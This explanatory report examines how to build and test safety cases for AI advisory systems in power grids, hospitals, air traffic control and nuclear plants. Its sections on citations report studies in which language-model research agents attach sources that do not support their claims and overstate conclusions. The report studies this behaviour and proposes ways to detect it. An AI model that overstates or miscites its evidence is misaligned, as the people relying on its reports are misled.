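The accurate calculation describes a grid that has settled into a steady state. Westerbeck and colleagues leave out short circuits and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles at all after a disturbance) because those calculations would take too long, and they rely on operators to do them when necessary. This is realistic only if the software finishes early enough. German planners have about 45 minutes for this stage of their work and Belgian planners less than 30, so the software has to finish within 15 minutes.

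The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved some of the missing effects. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's report that names oscillations and gaps in voltage control among many interacting causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, said that the circumstances far exceeded the N-1 criterion. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the panel also found a combination of causes, and a grid that passes every single-loss test can still fail when several things go wrong together.

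The check also depends on an accurate description of the grid. *Assessment of the N-1 voltage security of a future Nordic energy system* (2026) assumes that no lines are out for maintenance and that every voltage starts at its ideal value, and it leaves out lines below 220 kilovolts. Such assumptions may suit a long-term planning study, but a control room's check needs the actual state of the grid. If a wrong wind forecast leads the search to a bad action, that action will also pass a check that uses the same forecast.

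A physical model can leave out the effort of carrying out a recommendation. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes software that found a mathematically feasible arrangement for all 71 past German operating days tested. But operators said some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort, for example because they would have to coordinate them with power station staff.

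The same kind of check can also be applied to a learned model's suggestions. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to rank 2,030 switching actions on a simulated grid. In one version, the program simulates the neural network's top ten suggestions with and without the loss of a line, and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case load. If all ten would overload a line after a loss, it chooses the one that looks best with all lines in service. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and surviving every test scores 80, this version averaged 44.4, against 43.8 for a version that simulated actions without the loss of a line. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which was more than 3 points, and the median score was slightly lower with the extra check.

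The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the extra check helps. The program also skipped one line in its loss tests because losing that line always sets off a cascade of failures. This was practical for comparing programs, but a control room operator would have to know that the check omitted the worst case. The operator would also have to know when all ten suggestions had failed.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a program in which a language model proposes a repair, runs the same power-flow calculation and tries again until the calculation shows no violations, for up to 50 rounds. Repeated attempts make any weakness in the check more serious. If a check wrongly accepts 1% of bad actions and the model proposes 50 independent bad ones, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets through. A safety case should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the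 system should record how many failed.

### Recommendations written by language models

A language model may also recommend an action in prose, with reasons. In a hospital, for example, it might recommend an antibiotic on the grounds that the patient has pneumonia, no penicillin allergy and healthy kidneys. No single calculation can check the whole paragraph, but software can separate the statements and require evidence for each.

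Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a design along these lines. The language model retrieves documents and drafts its reasoning as a set of linked claims instead of free text. A conventional program then applies five rules before anything enters the official record:

- Each claim has at least one piece of evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
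- The evidence comes from an approved type of source.
- The draft includes every step that the organisation requires, such as an allergy check.
- No claims contradict each other unless the draft openly marks the conflict.
- Each generated part comes with the versions of the model and prompt, the documents retrieved and any changes that people made.

If a draft breaks a rule, the program lists the faults, and the language model or a person revises the draft. The model can still invent a claim, but the claim cannot enter the record without evidence or a person's approval.

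Moghaddam supports the design with reasoning and worked examples but does not test it on real cases, so nobody knows how often it would stop a harmful recommendation. The guarantee is also limited because the first rule requires a link to evidence but does not require the evidence to support the claim. A draft could link "no penicillin allergy" to the patient's list of current drugs, an approved document with no information about allergies, and the claim would pass. Requiring another draft after each failure might lead the model to attach any approved document it can find.

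*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended action. Moghaddam's rules address the first question and partly address the third. Answering the second requires comparing each claim with a passage in the source.

### How often cited sources support the text

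*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports from web searches, then used another model to judge whether each cited page supported the facts attached to it. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Raising the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

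The method may exaggerate the problem because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with higher figures. Support ranged from 78% to 94% in one, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality in the other. Results vary too much with the task and the scoring for a developer to assume that a figure from one of these tests applies to their own system.

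Newer models still overstate their evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for conclusions stronger or broader than the cited documents justified. One AI agent searched the documents for support, another searched for counter-evidence, and a third model scored the claim. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated about half, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%. A real source can partly support an overstated conclusion, so checking only for supporting passages would miss the problem.

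A correct answer can also lack a documented basis. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, asked three models to judge the risk of bias in 97 medical trials. When the researchers grouped the judgements into two broad categories, the models agreed with human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time. Yet a checking model found support in the trial reports for only 60% to 65% of the models' answers and explanations. It may have missed some support, since it saw only five retrieved passages for each answer. A hospital therefore cannot use a model's accuracy as evidence that the model's stated reasons are sound.

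*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tests a system closer to Moghaddam's design. The system splits an answer into single facts, compares each with medical guidelines and rewrites the ones it judges false. It also treats the patient's details in the question as evidence, since no guideline contains them. On 40 real cases from a cancer treatment meeting, the corrections improved half of the answers and worsened 7.5% of them. The system found 46% of the false facts.

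It found only 25% of the invented statements, but that figure comes from a handful of examples, since only about 1% of the 519 facts were invented. The underlying model, GPT-4o, is also old. The test supports using fact-checking to improve answers, but not relying on it to stop most errors. For some claims, the hospital could use ordinary software as a more reliable barrier, comparing a stated kidney result or drug dose directly with the patient's record. A doctor or pharmacist would then have fewer claims to judge.

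### An evidence record for one clearance

An evidence record stores what people need to check a recommendation later. The example below is for an invented clearance from an agent like the one in the Alan Turing Institute's case study. Two aircraft at the same height are each flying at 450 knots on paths that cross at a right angle. Each is 20 nautical miles from the crossing point, so they will collide unless someone intervenes.

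| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A copy of every value the model received | Positions, headings, heights and speeds of aircraft A and B |
| Input quality | The age and source of each value, and anything missing | Radar 4 seconds old; B's flight plan 52 minutes old; nothing missing |
| Versions | The exact model, settings and supporting software | Agent 4.2; turn-combining program 1.7; conflict checker 3.0 |
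| Output | What the operator saw, and when | 10:14:05, turn A left 30 degrees |
| Alternatives | Other actions considered, with their results | Left 20 degrees: 4.9 miles, failed. Right 30 degrees: 7.3 miles, passed |
| Checks | Each monitor or calculation and its result | Traffic within operating domain; closest distance 7.3 miles |
| Operator's decision | Accepted, changed or rejected, with times | Accepted at 10:14:20; A began turning at 10:14:35 |
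| Outcome | What happened afterwards | Closest distance 5.8 miles at 10:17:30 |

The record needs copies of the inputs, because a link to a live database may later lead to a corrected value that the model never received. If the recommendation came from a language model, the record also needs the prompt, the retrieved documents and the exact text of the recommendation, since the same model may write something different the next time. The system should also record cases where a monitor withholds advice or the operator ignores it. Without those cases, nobody could calculate how often the model fails or how often operators reject good advice.

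Suppose that an investigator wants to know why the aircraft came within 5.8 miles when the check predicted 7.3. For these two paths and a 30-degree left turn, the geometry gives

closest distance = 0.366 × distance from the crossing point when A turns

The check assumed that A would turn immediately, 20 miles from the crossing point. A turned 30 seconds later, when both aircraft were 16.25 miles from that point, which gives a closest distance of 5.9 miles. The delay explains almost all of the difference. By the same formula, a turn after about 50 seconds would have been too late, so the display should have removed the recommendation before then.

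Investigators can use the other fields in similar ways. If B's flight plan was wrong, they can search for every recommendation that relied on an old plan. If they find a fault in agent 4.2, they can list the clearances it recommended and run a corrected version on the stored inputs. They can also tell whether the conflict checker failed to raise an alarm or the controller accepted advice despite one. If a controller rejects a recommendation, a brief reason added after the busy period would help investigators tell bad advice from a difference in preference.

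The outcome field records that the aircraft stayed more than five miles apart, but that does not mean the left turn was the best choice. Nobody observed the right turn, so the record holds only a calculation of its effect. For a sepsis patient, the outcome may come weeks later and depend on many other treatments, so it would be even weaker evidence about a single dose.

The record also cannot show why the agent chose to turn left. Both 30-degree turns gave a closest distance of 7.3 miles, one taking A ahead of B and the other behind it. Rerunning the agent with altered inputs would show only what its choice depends on in the situations tested, and a written reason stored with the clearance might not reflect how the agent actually made the choice.

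## Building the argument and testing it for gaps

To turn test results, simulator studies and thousands of evidence records into a safety case, someone has to decide what claim the evidence should establish, connect the evidence to that claim and look for gaps. Adelard judges that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, so most of the argument has to concern the system around the model, including its operators.

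### The top-level claim

Adelard describes three claims that could go at the top, and a company may use different ones for different hazards.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Advice it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The system can tolerate any failure of the AI | The full range of outputs, and an analysis showing that every value and combination is harmless | A pump setting within narrow fixed limits |
| Other parts of the system prevent the hazard | A list of hazards, tests of each barrier against the AI's own errors, and a safe fallback | A clearance or grid change that someone can check in time |
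| The risk is ALARP because the AI removes greater risks than it adds | A measured comparison with the best alternative, and reasons for rejecting further precautions | A sepsis dose, which nobody can calculate exactly |

The tolerance claim looks simplest, but it rarely suits operational recommendations because useful advice can usually affect safety through the person who follows it. Adelard gives the example of an AI that looks for trends in a plant's logs. The AI has no connection to the shutdown system, but an operator may read its conclusions and decide not to shut the plant down. An air traffic clearance cannot meet the claim, because any heading is dangerous in some traffic.

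To argue that other parts of the system prevent the hazard, a company has to know where the advice stops being safe and where it stops being useful. In a thunderstorm, the air traffic agent might keep recommending turns that a conflict checker blocks. The aircraft would stay apart, but the controller would get no help. Adelard wants the system to be both safe and effective in normal operation, with monitors that intervene when it stops being safe or effective. This boundary is hard to find because a learned model can fail in the middle of its normal range, as the invented dosing model did at a pressure of 62.

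The trade-off claim depends on what the AI improves. If it does something that no person or conventional program can do, the benefit may be large, but it is hard for anyone to tell when it fails or to take over. If it does an existing job better, a fallback exists, but the company has to show that the improvement justifies the new risks. Adelard also suggests using AI as a second opinion that alerts operators when it disagrees with them. The benefit disappears if operators ignore the alerts, or become careless because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

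ALARP requires more than a net reduction in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers working alone issue 20 dangerous clearances in a million. With the agent they avoid 12 of these but accept three new ones, which leaves 11. If a cheap conflict checker would stop two of the three new ones, the company has to install it, even though the agent has already made the sector safer.

### The BIG argument

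The top-level claim needs a structure beneath it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose one that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". They want developers to weigh safety against other values, connect technical claims to social ones, and keep to established safety practice. The argument has four linked modules:

- **Ethics:** who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether the trade-offs are fair.
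- **The whole system:** its hazards and barriers, both inside and outside the operating domain.
- **A model for one purpose:** its data, training and tests, following the AMLAS guidance.
- **A general-purpose model:** what a model such as a chatbot can do across many tasks, and how well its safeguards work.

The air traffic agent would need the first three. A sepsis adviser built on a general language model would need all four.

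The ethics module rules out arrangements in which one group bears the risk and gets none of the benefit. For the agent, the team would have to consider the airlines that save fuel, the passengers who share the risk and the controllers who may lose some freedom to decide. Losing that freedom could also make operations less safe, because a controller who does not feel free to refuse the agent's advice is a weak barrier against its errors.

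The system module has to describe how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues cite a study of drug infusions in intensive care. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may tell a nurse to start the drug and write the order later. Software that waits for the electronic prescription could delay treatment, and a team that had read only the procedure would miss this hazard.

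The method also separates the safety argument from the reasons for trusting it. A black square on the diagram marks a step that needs its own justification. A square beside a list of hazards, for example, leads to an account of how the team looked for them. Habli and colleagues describe the structure and leave each team to supply the details, so using all the modules does not show that the evidence is strong enough.

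### Types of claim, argument and evidence

Lee and colleagues offer smaller reusable parts, which they developed from a review of 112 studies. They group claims by the reason a system might be safe:

| Type of claim | Meaning | Example for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | The system is safe, or at least as safe as something else | Sectors with the agent have no more dangerous clearances than sectors without it |
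| Constrained | The system is safe within stated limits | The agent is safe in one sector with no more than 15 aircraft |
| Capability-limited | The system cannot do the harmful thing | The agent cannot send instructions to pilots |

A capability limit is much easier to defend when it comes from outside the model than when it comes from training. An engineer can inspect the equipment and confirm that an agent with no link to the radio cannot transmit. If the agent has a link but has learned not to use it, the engineer has to rely on tests of its behaviour.

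The framework has five main types of argument: that several protections work together, that the system compares well with a baseline, that the developer has found and dealt with the causes of failure, that the estimated risk is low enough, and that the developer has followed a recognised standard. Evidence may come from tests, comparisons, risk models, experts, mathematical proofs, operating records or studies of the model's internals. The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues intend them to help people build a case, without requiring each item to fit a single type.

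The review found three common weaknesses in assurance cases. In many cases, the claim is that a system is "no worse" than a baseline, without establishing how safe the baseline is or setting a limit. Many do not state whether the evidence is independent, recent or reproducible. No more than about 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring once the system is in use.

A wildfire detector described by Habli and colleagues avoids part of the first weakness. It must detect 95% of the active fires that its satellite images capture and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Both requirements are testable, but the developer would still have to show that 52 false alarms a month is acceptable.

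### An illustrative case for the air traffic agent

The following case is an illustration based on a hypothetical trial. Nobody has submitted this argument to a regulator, and a real team would still have to gather most of the evidence. In the trial, a frozen agent recommends clearances in one sector, a conventional program checks them for conflicts, a controller decides, and a safety officer watches.

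| No. | Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using the agent's recommendations in the trial is acceptably safe | Claims 2 to 10 | The other nine claims could be true and this one false |
| 2 | The team has found the hazards that the recommendations could cause | Workshops with controllers, pilots and outside safety engineers | Nobody can list everything a learned model might recommend |
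| 3 | The agent gives advice only within its operating domain | Tests of a monitor that withholds advice in unusual traffic or weather | Traffic can pass the monitor's rules and still be new to the agent |
| 4 | The simulator is accurate enough to test the agent | Comparison of simulated and recorded flights | Rare events, such as radio failures, are missing |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's clearances are dangerous | 30,000 simulated clearances without a dangerous one, and a pass in Machine Basic Training | Both tests use the simulator |
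| 6 | The checker withholds clearances that would bring aircraft too close | Tests on both sides of the five-mile limit | The checker and the agent use the same flight plans |
| 7 | The controller or safety officer stops dangerous clearances that the checker misses | Simulated shifts with planted errors | Attention may fade after a long run of good advice |
| 8 | The controller can manage the traffic if the advice stops | Drills in which it stops without warning | Skills may fade as the trial goes on |
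| 9 | The trial uses the tested version and records every recommendation | Version checks and a sample of evidence records | Shared software, such as radar processing, may change unnoticed |
| 10 | The remaining risk is ALARP | The precautions rejected, with their costs, and a comparison with existing tools | Nobody has measured the agent's benefit in live traffic |

The evidence is strongest for claim 6, because engineers can calculate the distance between two aircraft without knowing why the agent chose a turn. Claim 7 is much less secure. In the most comparable experiment, doctors failed to stop 17% of unsafe sepsis advice, and the figure for controllers is unknown. Claim 5 would also be hard to establish, since neither agent that has taken Machine Basic Training met its safety standard.

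### Attacking the case

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method sets a demanding test for each step of an argument. If all the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Claim 1 fails this test. Claims 2 to 10 could all be true, yet two aircraft could come too close while a controller spends 20 seconds judging a good recommendation about another pair. The team may have listed distraction as a hazard under claim 2, but no other claim deals with it.

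The team could add an eleventh claim, that judging the advice leaves enough time for the rest of the traffic. Its evidence would be a comparison of simulated shifts with and without the agent. Under Assurance 2.0, the team would also add a "side-claim" stating the condition for the step to work, here that claims 3 to 11 deal with every hazard found under claim 2. A reviewer could then check the list for any hazards that those claims don't cover.

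Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, describe three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. All three kinds apply to the air traffic case:

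| Claim | Defeater | Kind | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Simulated descents are more regular than real ones | Rebutting | Restrict the trial to level aircraft |
| 5 | The 30,000 clearances came from only 300 traffic samples | Undercutting | Run many more samples |
| 6 | The checker assumes that pilots turn at once | Rebutting | Calculate the result of delays as well |
| 7 | The controllers knew that the study was about catching errors | Undermining | Plant errors in ordinary training shifts |

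The defeater against claim 5 is the most damaging because clearances from one traffic sample may succeed or fail together, like repeated recommendations for the same sepsis patient. If only 300 cases were independent, the evidence would support a limit of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

Responding to a defeater can weaken another part of the case. If the team restricts the trial to level aircraft, it no longer needs accurate simulated descents, but the agent helps the controller less and claim 10 becomes harder to defend. The team could instead try to rebut the defeater, for example by making the simulated descents far more irregular and showing that the agent still keeps aircraft apart.

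In a finished case, the team has refuted every defeater or accepted it openly as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the refuted ones, so that reviewers can see whether the team has already considered their doubts. Their standard for stopping is "indefeasibility", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. This depends on what the people judging can imagine, so a team that has never dealt with a radio failure may decide too easily that it has met the standard.

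One remedy is to have a separate group write a counter-case arguing that the agent is unsafe. Checklists can help too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) groups the doubts that arise in published safety cases, but its usefulness to engineers still needs testing.

### How much confidence the evidence justifies

Even without an obvious defeater, evidence may be too weak to change anyone's mind. Bloomfield and Rushby first separate what a test measured from what the team wants to conclude. "The agent issued 30,000 safe clearances in the simulator" is a measured claim, and "the agent will rarely issue a dangerous clearance in this sector" is a useful claim. To infer the second from the first, the team needs a reason, in this case that the simulator is accurate and the traffic samples are representative.

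They also ask whether the evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. One measure they use is

weight = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

Here E is the evidence, C is the useful claim, and P is probability. If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero.

Suppose a safe agent would certainly complete a 90-minute examination without a loss of separation, and an unsafe one would lose separation once every ten hours on average. The unsafe agent would still have an 86% chance of doing the same, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.16. Someone who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be only 54% confident that it is safe after a clean examination.

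Combining such figures into a score for the whole case is more controversial. One cautious method adds up the doubts. If the team is 95% confident in each of nine supporting claims, the total doubt could be as high as 45%, which leaves 55% confidence that all nine are true. If the claims were independent, that confidence would be 63%. Neither calculation would have revealed the missing claim about distraction, because both cover only the claims that the team wrote down.

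The inputs are also often expert opinions, and multiplying them does not make them more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the existing ways of calculating confidence in a case as "fairly weak" and see their main value in deciding how much effort each risk deserves. They prefer to examine the logic, the defeaters and the remaining risks as well. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that another of their papers, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argues that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement.

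Numbers are still useful for showing what a doubt could mean. Suppose the team is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If it knows nothing about the other 5% of possibilities, the agent might fail every time in those cases, and the overall chance of failure could be about 5%. If the team can rule out a rate above 1 in 100, the worst case improves to

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

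or about 1 in 1,700. That is still six times the original limit. A team therefore needs evidence about how bad things could be if its main claim is wrong.

Reviewers without a score have to decide which doubts are small enough to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day. It assumes for the exercise that the remaining doubt, about the speed of detection, is minor, so the method allows reviewers to ignore it when weighing the evidence. The method gives no threshold for "minor", so practitioners have to propose one for their own system. For the air traffic agent, a 30-second delay could be minor in light traffic and serious when aircraft are converging.

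Some claims avoid much of this difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough suitable material. This argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, the lack of a radio link is better evidence that the agent cannot instruct pilots than any number of tests in which it did not instruct them.

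### When two tests share one flaw

Two pieces of evidence can seem to support each other when they would both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a safe agent always passes a simulated test and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the team starts 50% confident that the agent is safe, one pass raises its confidence to 83%. A second pass in an independent test with the same error rate would raise it to 96%.

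Now suppose that an unsafe agent passes the first test only because the simulator makes descents too regular, and that the second test uses the same simulator. Every unsafe agent that passed the first test will also pass the second, so a second pass should leave the team's confidence at 83%.

To find these links, the team can trace each result back to the data, software and people behind it. In the illustrative case, claims 5, 7 and 8 all rely on simulated traffic, so one fault in the simulator could weaken all three. Running the agent silently beside live operations would strengthen the case more than simulating another 30,000 clearances, because that evidence would probably have different faults. Training a second agent would help less if it learned from the same simulator. Adelard says incomplete requirements and incorrect training data can also make several AI systems fail together.

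### Criticisms of safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Defeaters and counter-cases are the main response to this confirmation bias, but they help only if someone raises doubts that could invalidate the case. A team under pressure can invent weak defeaters and refute them, which makes the case look more thorough without testing it.

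Another criticism of safety cases is that the document replaces thinking about risk. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 killed all 14 people on board. Habli and colleagues recount that the 2009 Nimrod Review drew attention to the risk of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise that does little to improve safety. They reply that a safety case is a shared way of thinking about risk, and that the document is only part of it. This is a reasonable aim but a weak defence, because supporters can blame any failure on people who did not think in the right way.

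Long documents make the problem worse. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may struggle to find the argument and check the presentation instead. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators write a short statement explaining why the system is safe and under what conditions. A table listing each claim and its weakest point would also make it harder to hide a problem in a long document.

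The most serious criticism of safety cases is the lack of evidence that they reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, accept that industries adopt it because it seems sensible, not because studies have proved its value. Its effect would be hard to isolate because accidents are rare and new safety case requirements often arrive with other reforms. Supporters can reply that the usual alternative, a list of required development measures, also lacks evidence for machine learning. That is a reason to try safety cases for AI, but it does not show that they work. Researchers could learn something sooner by planting flaws in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

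### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can draft a long case in minutes, which makes the old worry about paperwork more pressing. In early work by Shahandashti and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo answered 22 questions about a notation for defeaters and averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (incorrect). The questions tested whether it knew the notation, not whether it could find flaws in a real case.

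Later research has focused more on whether the content is sound. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports that most existing methods rely on the model's training instead of documents about the product. They produce arguments that follow the rules of the notation but may be unsound or factually wrong. For instance, a model could write "the conflict checker has passed boundary tests" because safety cases often contain such sentences, even though nobody has run the tests.

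Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 171 defeaters that an earlier team had generated with a language model. They came from safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. One useful doubt among them was that the accelerator's case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses.

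Two experts scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it lay in the case and why it mattered, and they often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.442, for where the flaw lay in the cruise control case, and the lowest was −0.024, for why the flaw mattered in the same case. On that question, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as chance would produce.

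Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters, using examples on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.84. The program could save time in sorting large numbers of defeaters, but the experts' shared judgements may be easiest to reproduce on clear-cut examples. The score also does not show that the program can recognise a doubt that would change a safety decision. Two experts who disagree may each have noticed something real, and a program that always gives one answer would hide the disagreement.

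Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models followed written rules based on established review criteria, and the researchers measured how coherent, useful and informative their reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to help. The researchers concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

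All four models are more than a year old, and current ones may do much better. But a coherent and informative review can still miss the most important gap. A stronger test would give models and experienced reviewers the same cases with planted flaws, such as the missing claim about distraction, and compare how many flaws each group found and how many false alarms it raised. If the models and the people missed different flaws, using both would be worthwhile even if the models found fewer.

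A narrower use of a language model relies less on its judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tools in which the model translates claims into a formal structure and an ordinary reasoning program checks them for contradictions. The check could reveal that one part of a case assumes level flight while another relies on tests of descending aircraft. But it would miss a bad simulator that both parts depend on, and the translation may contain mistakes.

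Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people write good cases because they struggle or in spite of it. If the struggle is what makes engineers notice hazards, a model that removes it could produce a better document and a less safe system. If it is mostly wasted effort on formatting and cross-references, automation would free time for harder questions. No experiment described here tests which explanation is right, but one could compare teams that write their own cases with teams that edit a model's draft, by counting the planted hazards each team finds in the system itself.

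## Regulatory review and keeping the case valid

After a company has written a safety case for an advisory system and checked it for weaknesses, it still has to persuade regulators. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reviews the cases for nuclear sites, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software, and the Civil Aviation Authority oversees air traffic control. Reviewers cannot repeat all of a company's tests, so they check the argument and examine a sample of the evidence.

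In an exercise that ended in March 2026, ONR and four nuclear companies organised this kind of review around three claims: the system's requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them. Tests before launch can support the second claim but not the third, because a model that passed in January may give poor advice in June even if nobody has changed it.

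### Production excellence and independent checks

ONR expects a two-part justification for software that matters to nuclear safety. The first part, production excellence, involves demonstrating that the developers worked to high standards at every stage from specification to final testing. The second part, independent confidence-building measures, consists of checks of the finished product by people who did not build it, such as analysing the code or running thousands of random tests.

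Both parts are harder to satisfy for learned models. A team can write flawless training code for a sepsis model that still recommends dangerous doses, because the doses depend on the data and the reward function. The demonstration of excellence would have to cover the choice of data and reward function too, and Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) says that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing a system.

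The independent team can read every line of a program that caps the dose, but it learns little from reading the model's parameters. It can run its own tests, but if it takes its test cases from the same hospital's records as the developers did, both teams will miss the same kinds of patient.

Adelard, a consultancy, suggests that ONR consider replacing the two parts with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence about specific properties of the system. This approach, which is not ONR policy, would suit learned models better, but a detailed argument does not by itself require anyone outside the developer's team to check the product. If ONR adopted the idea, it would need to keep the requirement for an outside check as a separate claim.

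### The nuclear sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project on image-recognition AI, to which companies brought three proposals.

| Proposal | What the AI would do | Target or current performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Find defects in radiographs of welds and decide which need action | Detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with such defects and samples the rest |
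| Sludge handling | Estimate how runny nuclear waste sludge is and advise an operator how far to fill a storage skip | Characterise at least two of every three drops correctly | Qualified staff make the decision |
| Waste sorting | Pick out particular items from mixed waste | Detects about 80% now; the manual process makes no sorting errors | A gamma detector checks the items that the AI identifies |

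The weld target is the current industry standard. A model could meet it by finding all 29 defects in a test of 29, since a model that finds only 90% of defects would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). Even 29 defects may be hard to collect, because good manufacturing produces few. The target also allows the model to miss one defect in ten, and the radiographer checks only a sample of the films the model clears. If the model missed two defects and the radiographer checked 5% of the cleared films, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 10%. The safety case would therefore need other protection against a leaking weld.

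The developers trained and tested the weld models only on images that contained defects, so the tests cannot show how often the AI would raise a false alarm over a sound weld. ONR wants the requirements to specify the balance between missed defects, which threaten safety, and false alarms, which create unnecessary work.

The sludge system is the closest of the three to an operational recommendation. Staff would drop a sample, and the AI would measure on video how the drop changes shape. The system's target, which ONR describes as preliminary, leaves a lot unspecified despite looking precise. If each reading had an independent 80% chance of being right, about 90% of sets of three would contain at least two correct readings. But the readings are likely to share errors, because all three drops come from the same sludge and are filmed by the same camera. The operator also needs to know what to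 do when the readings disagree.

In waste sorting, the gamma detector can show when the AI has picked out the wrong item. But if it checks only the items the AI picks out, it cannot catch the one in five that the AI misses.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it states that this finding is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. All the models were frozen, learned from labelled examples and performed a single task, so the exercise provides little evidence about reinforcement learning agents or language models.

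Some of ONR's findings apply more widely:

- A company can buy an AI product but remains legally accountable for safety, so it needs staff who can judge the product. Suppliers may resist handing over evidence that they regard as commercially secret.
- Moving an AI system to a new use means assessing and validating it again, although experience from the first use may speed this up.
- Companies can begin with strict controls and relax them once operating experience shows that they are unnecessary. They may have to design the plant with that flexibility from the start.

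### The route map

Adelard recommends that the nuclear industry introduce AI in four stages, beginning with the least critical uses.

| Stage | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No direct effect on safety functions | Predicting which parts need maintenance |
| 2 | Safety-related work that other equipment can keep within safe bounds | Control within hard limits, with monitors that catch most failures |
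| 3 | Safety-related work that is hard to check, where a failure would have tolerable consequences | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
| 4 | Safety-critical work under tight restrictions, where the risk it removes justifies its use | AI that may act only under effective human supervision |

Advice does not always belong in the first stage. Adelard rates it as low risk in general, but warns that it could be high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. A second rating depends partly on whether anyone would notice a failure. An obvious error that affects a safety-critical function rates as medium, and one that is plausible but wrong rates as high. Bad recommendations are often plausible, so a proposed plant adjustment can need more assurance than its label suggests.

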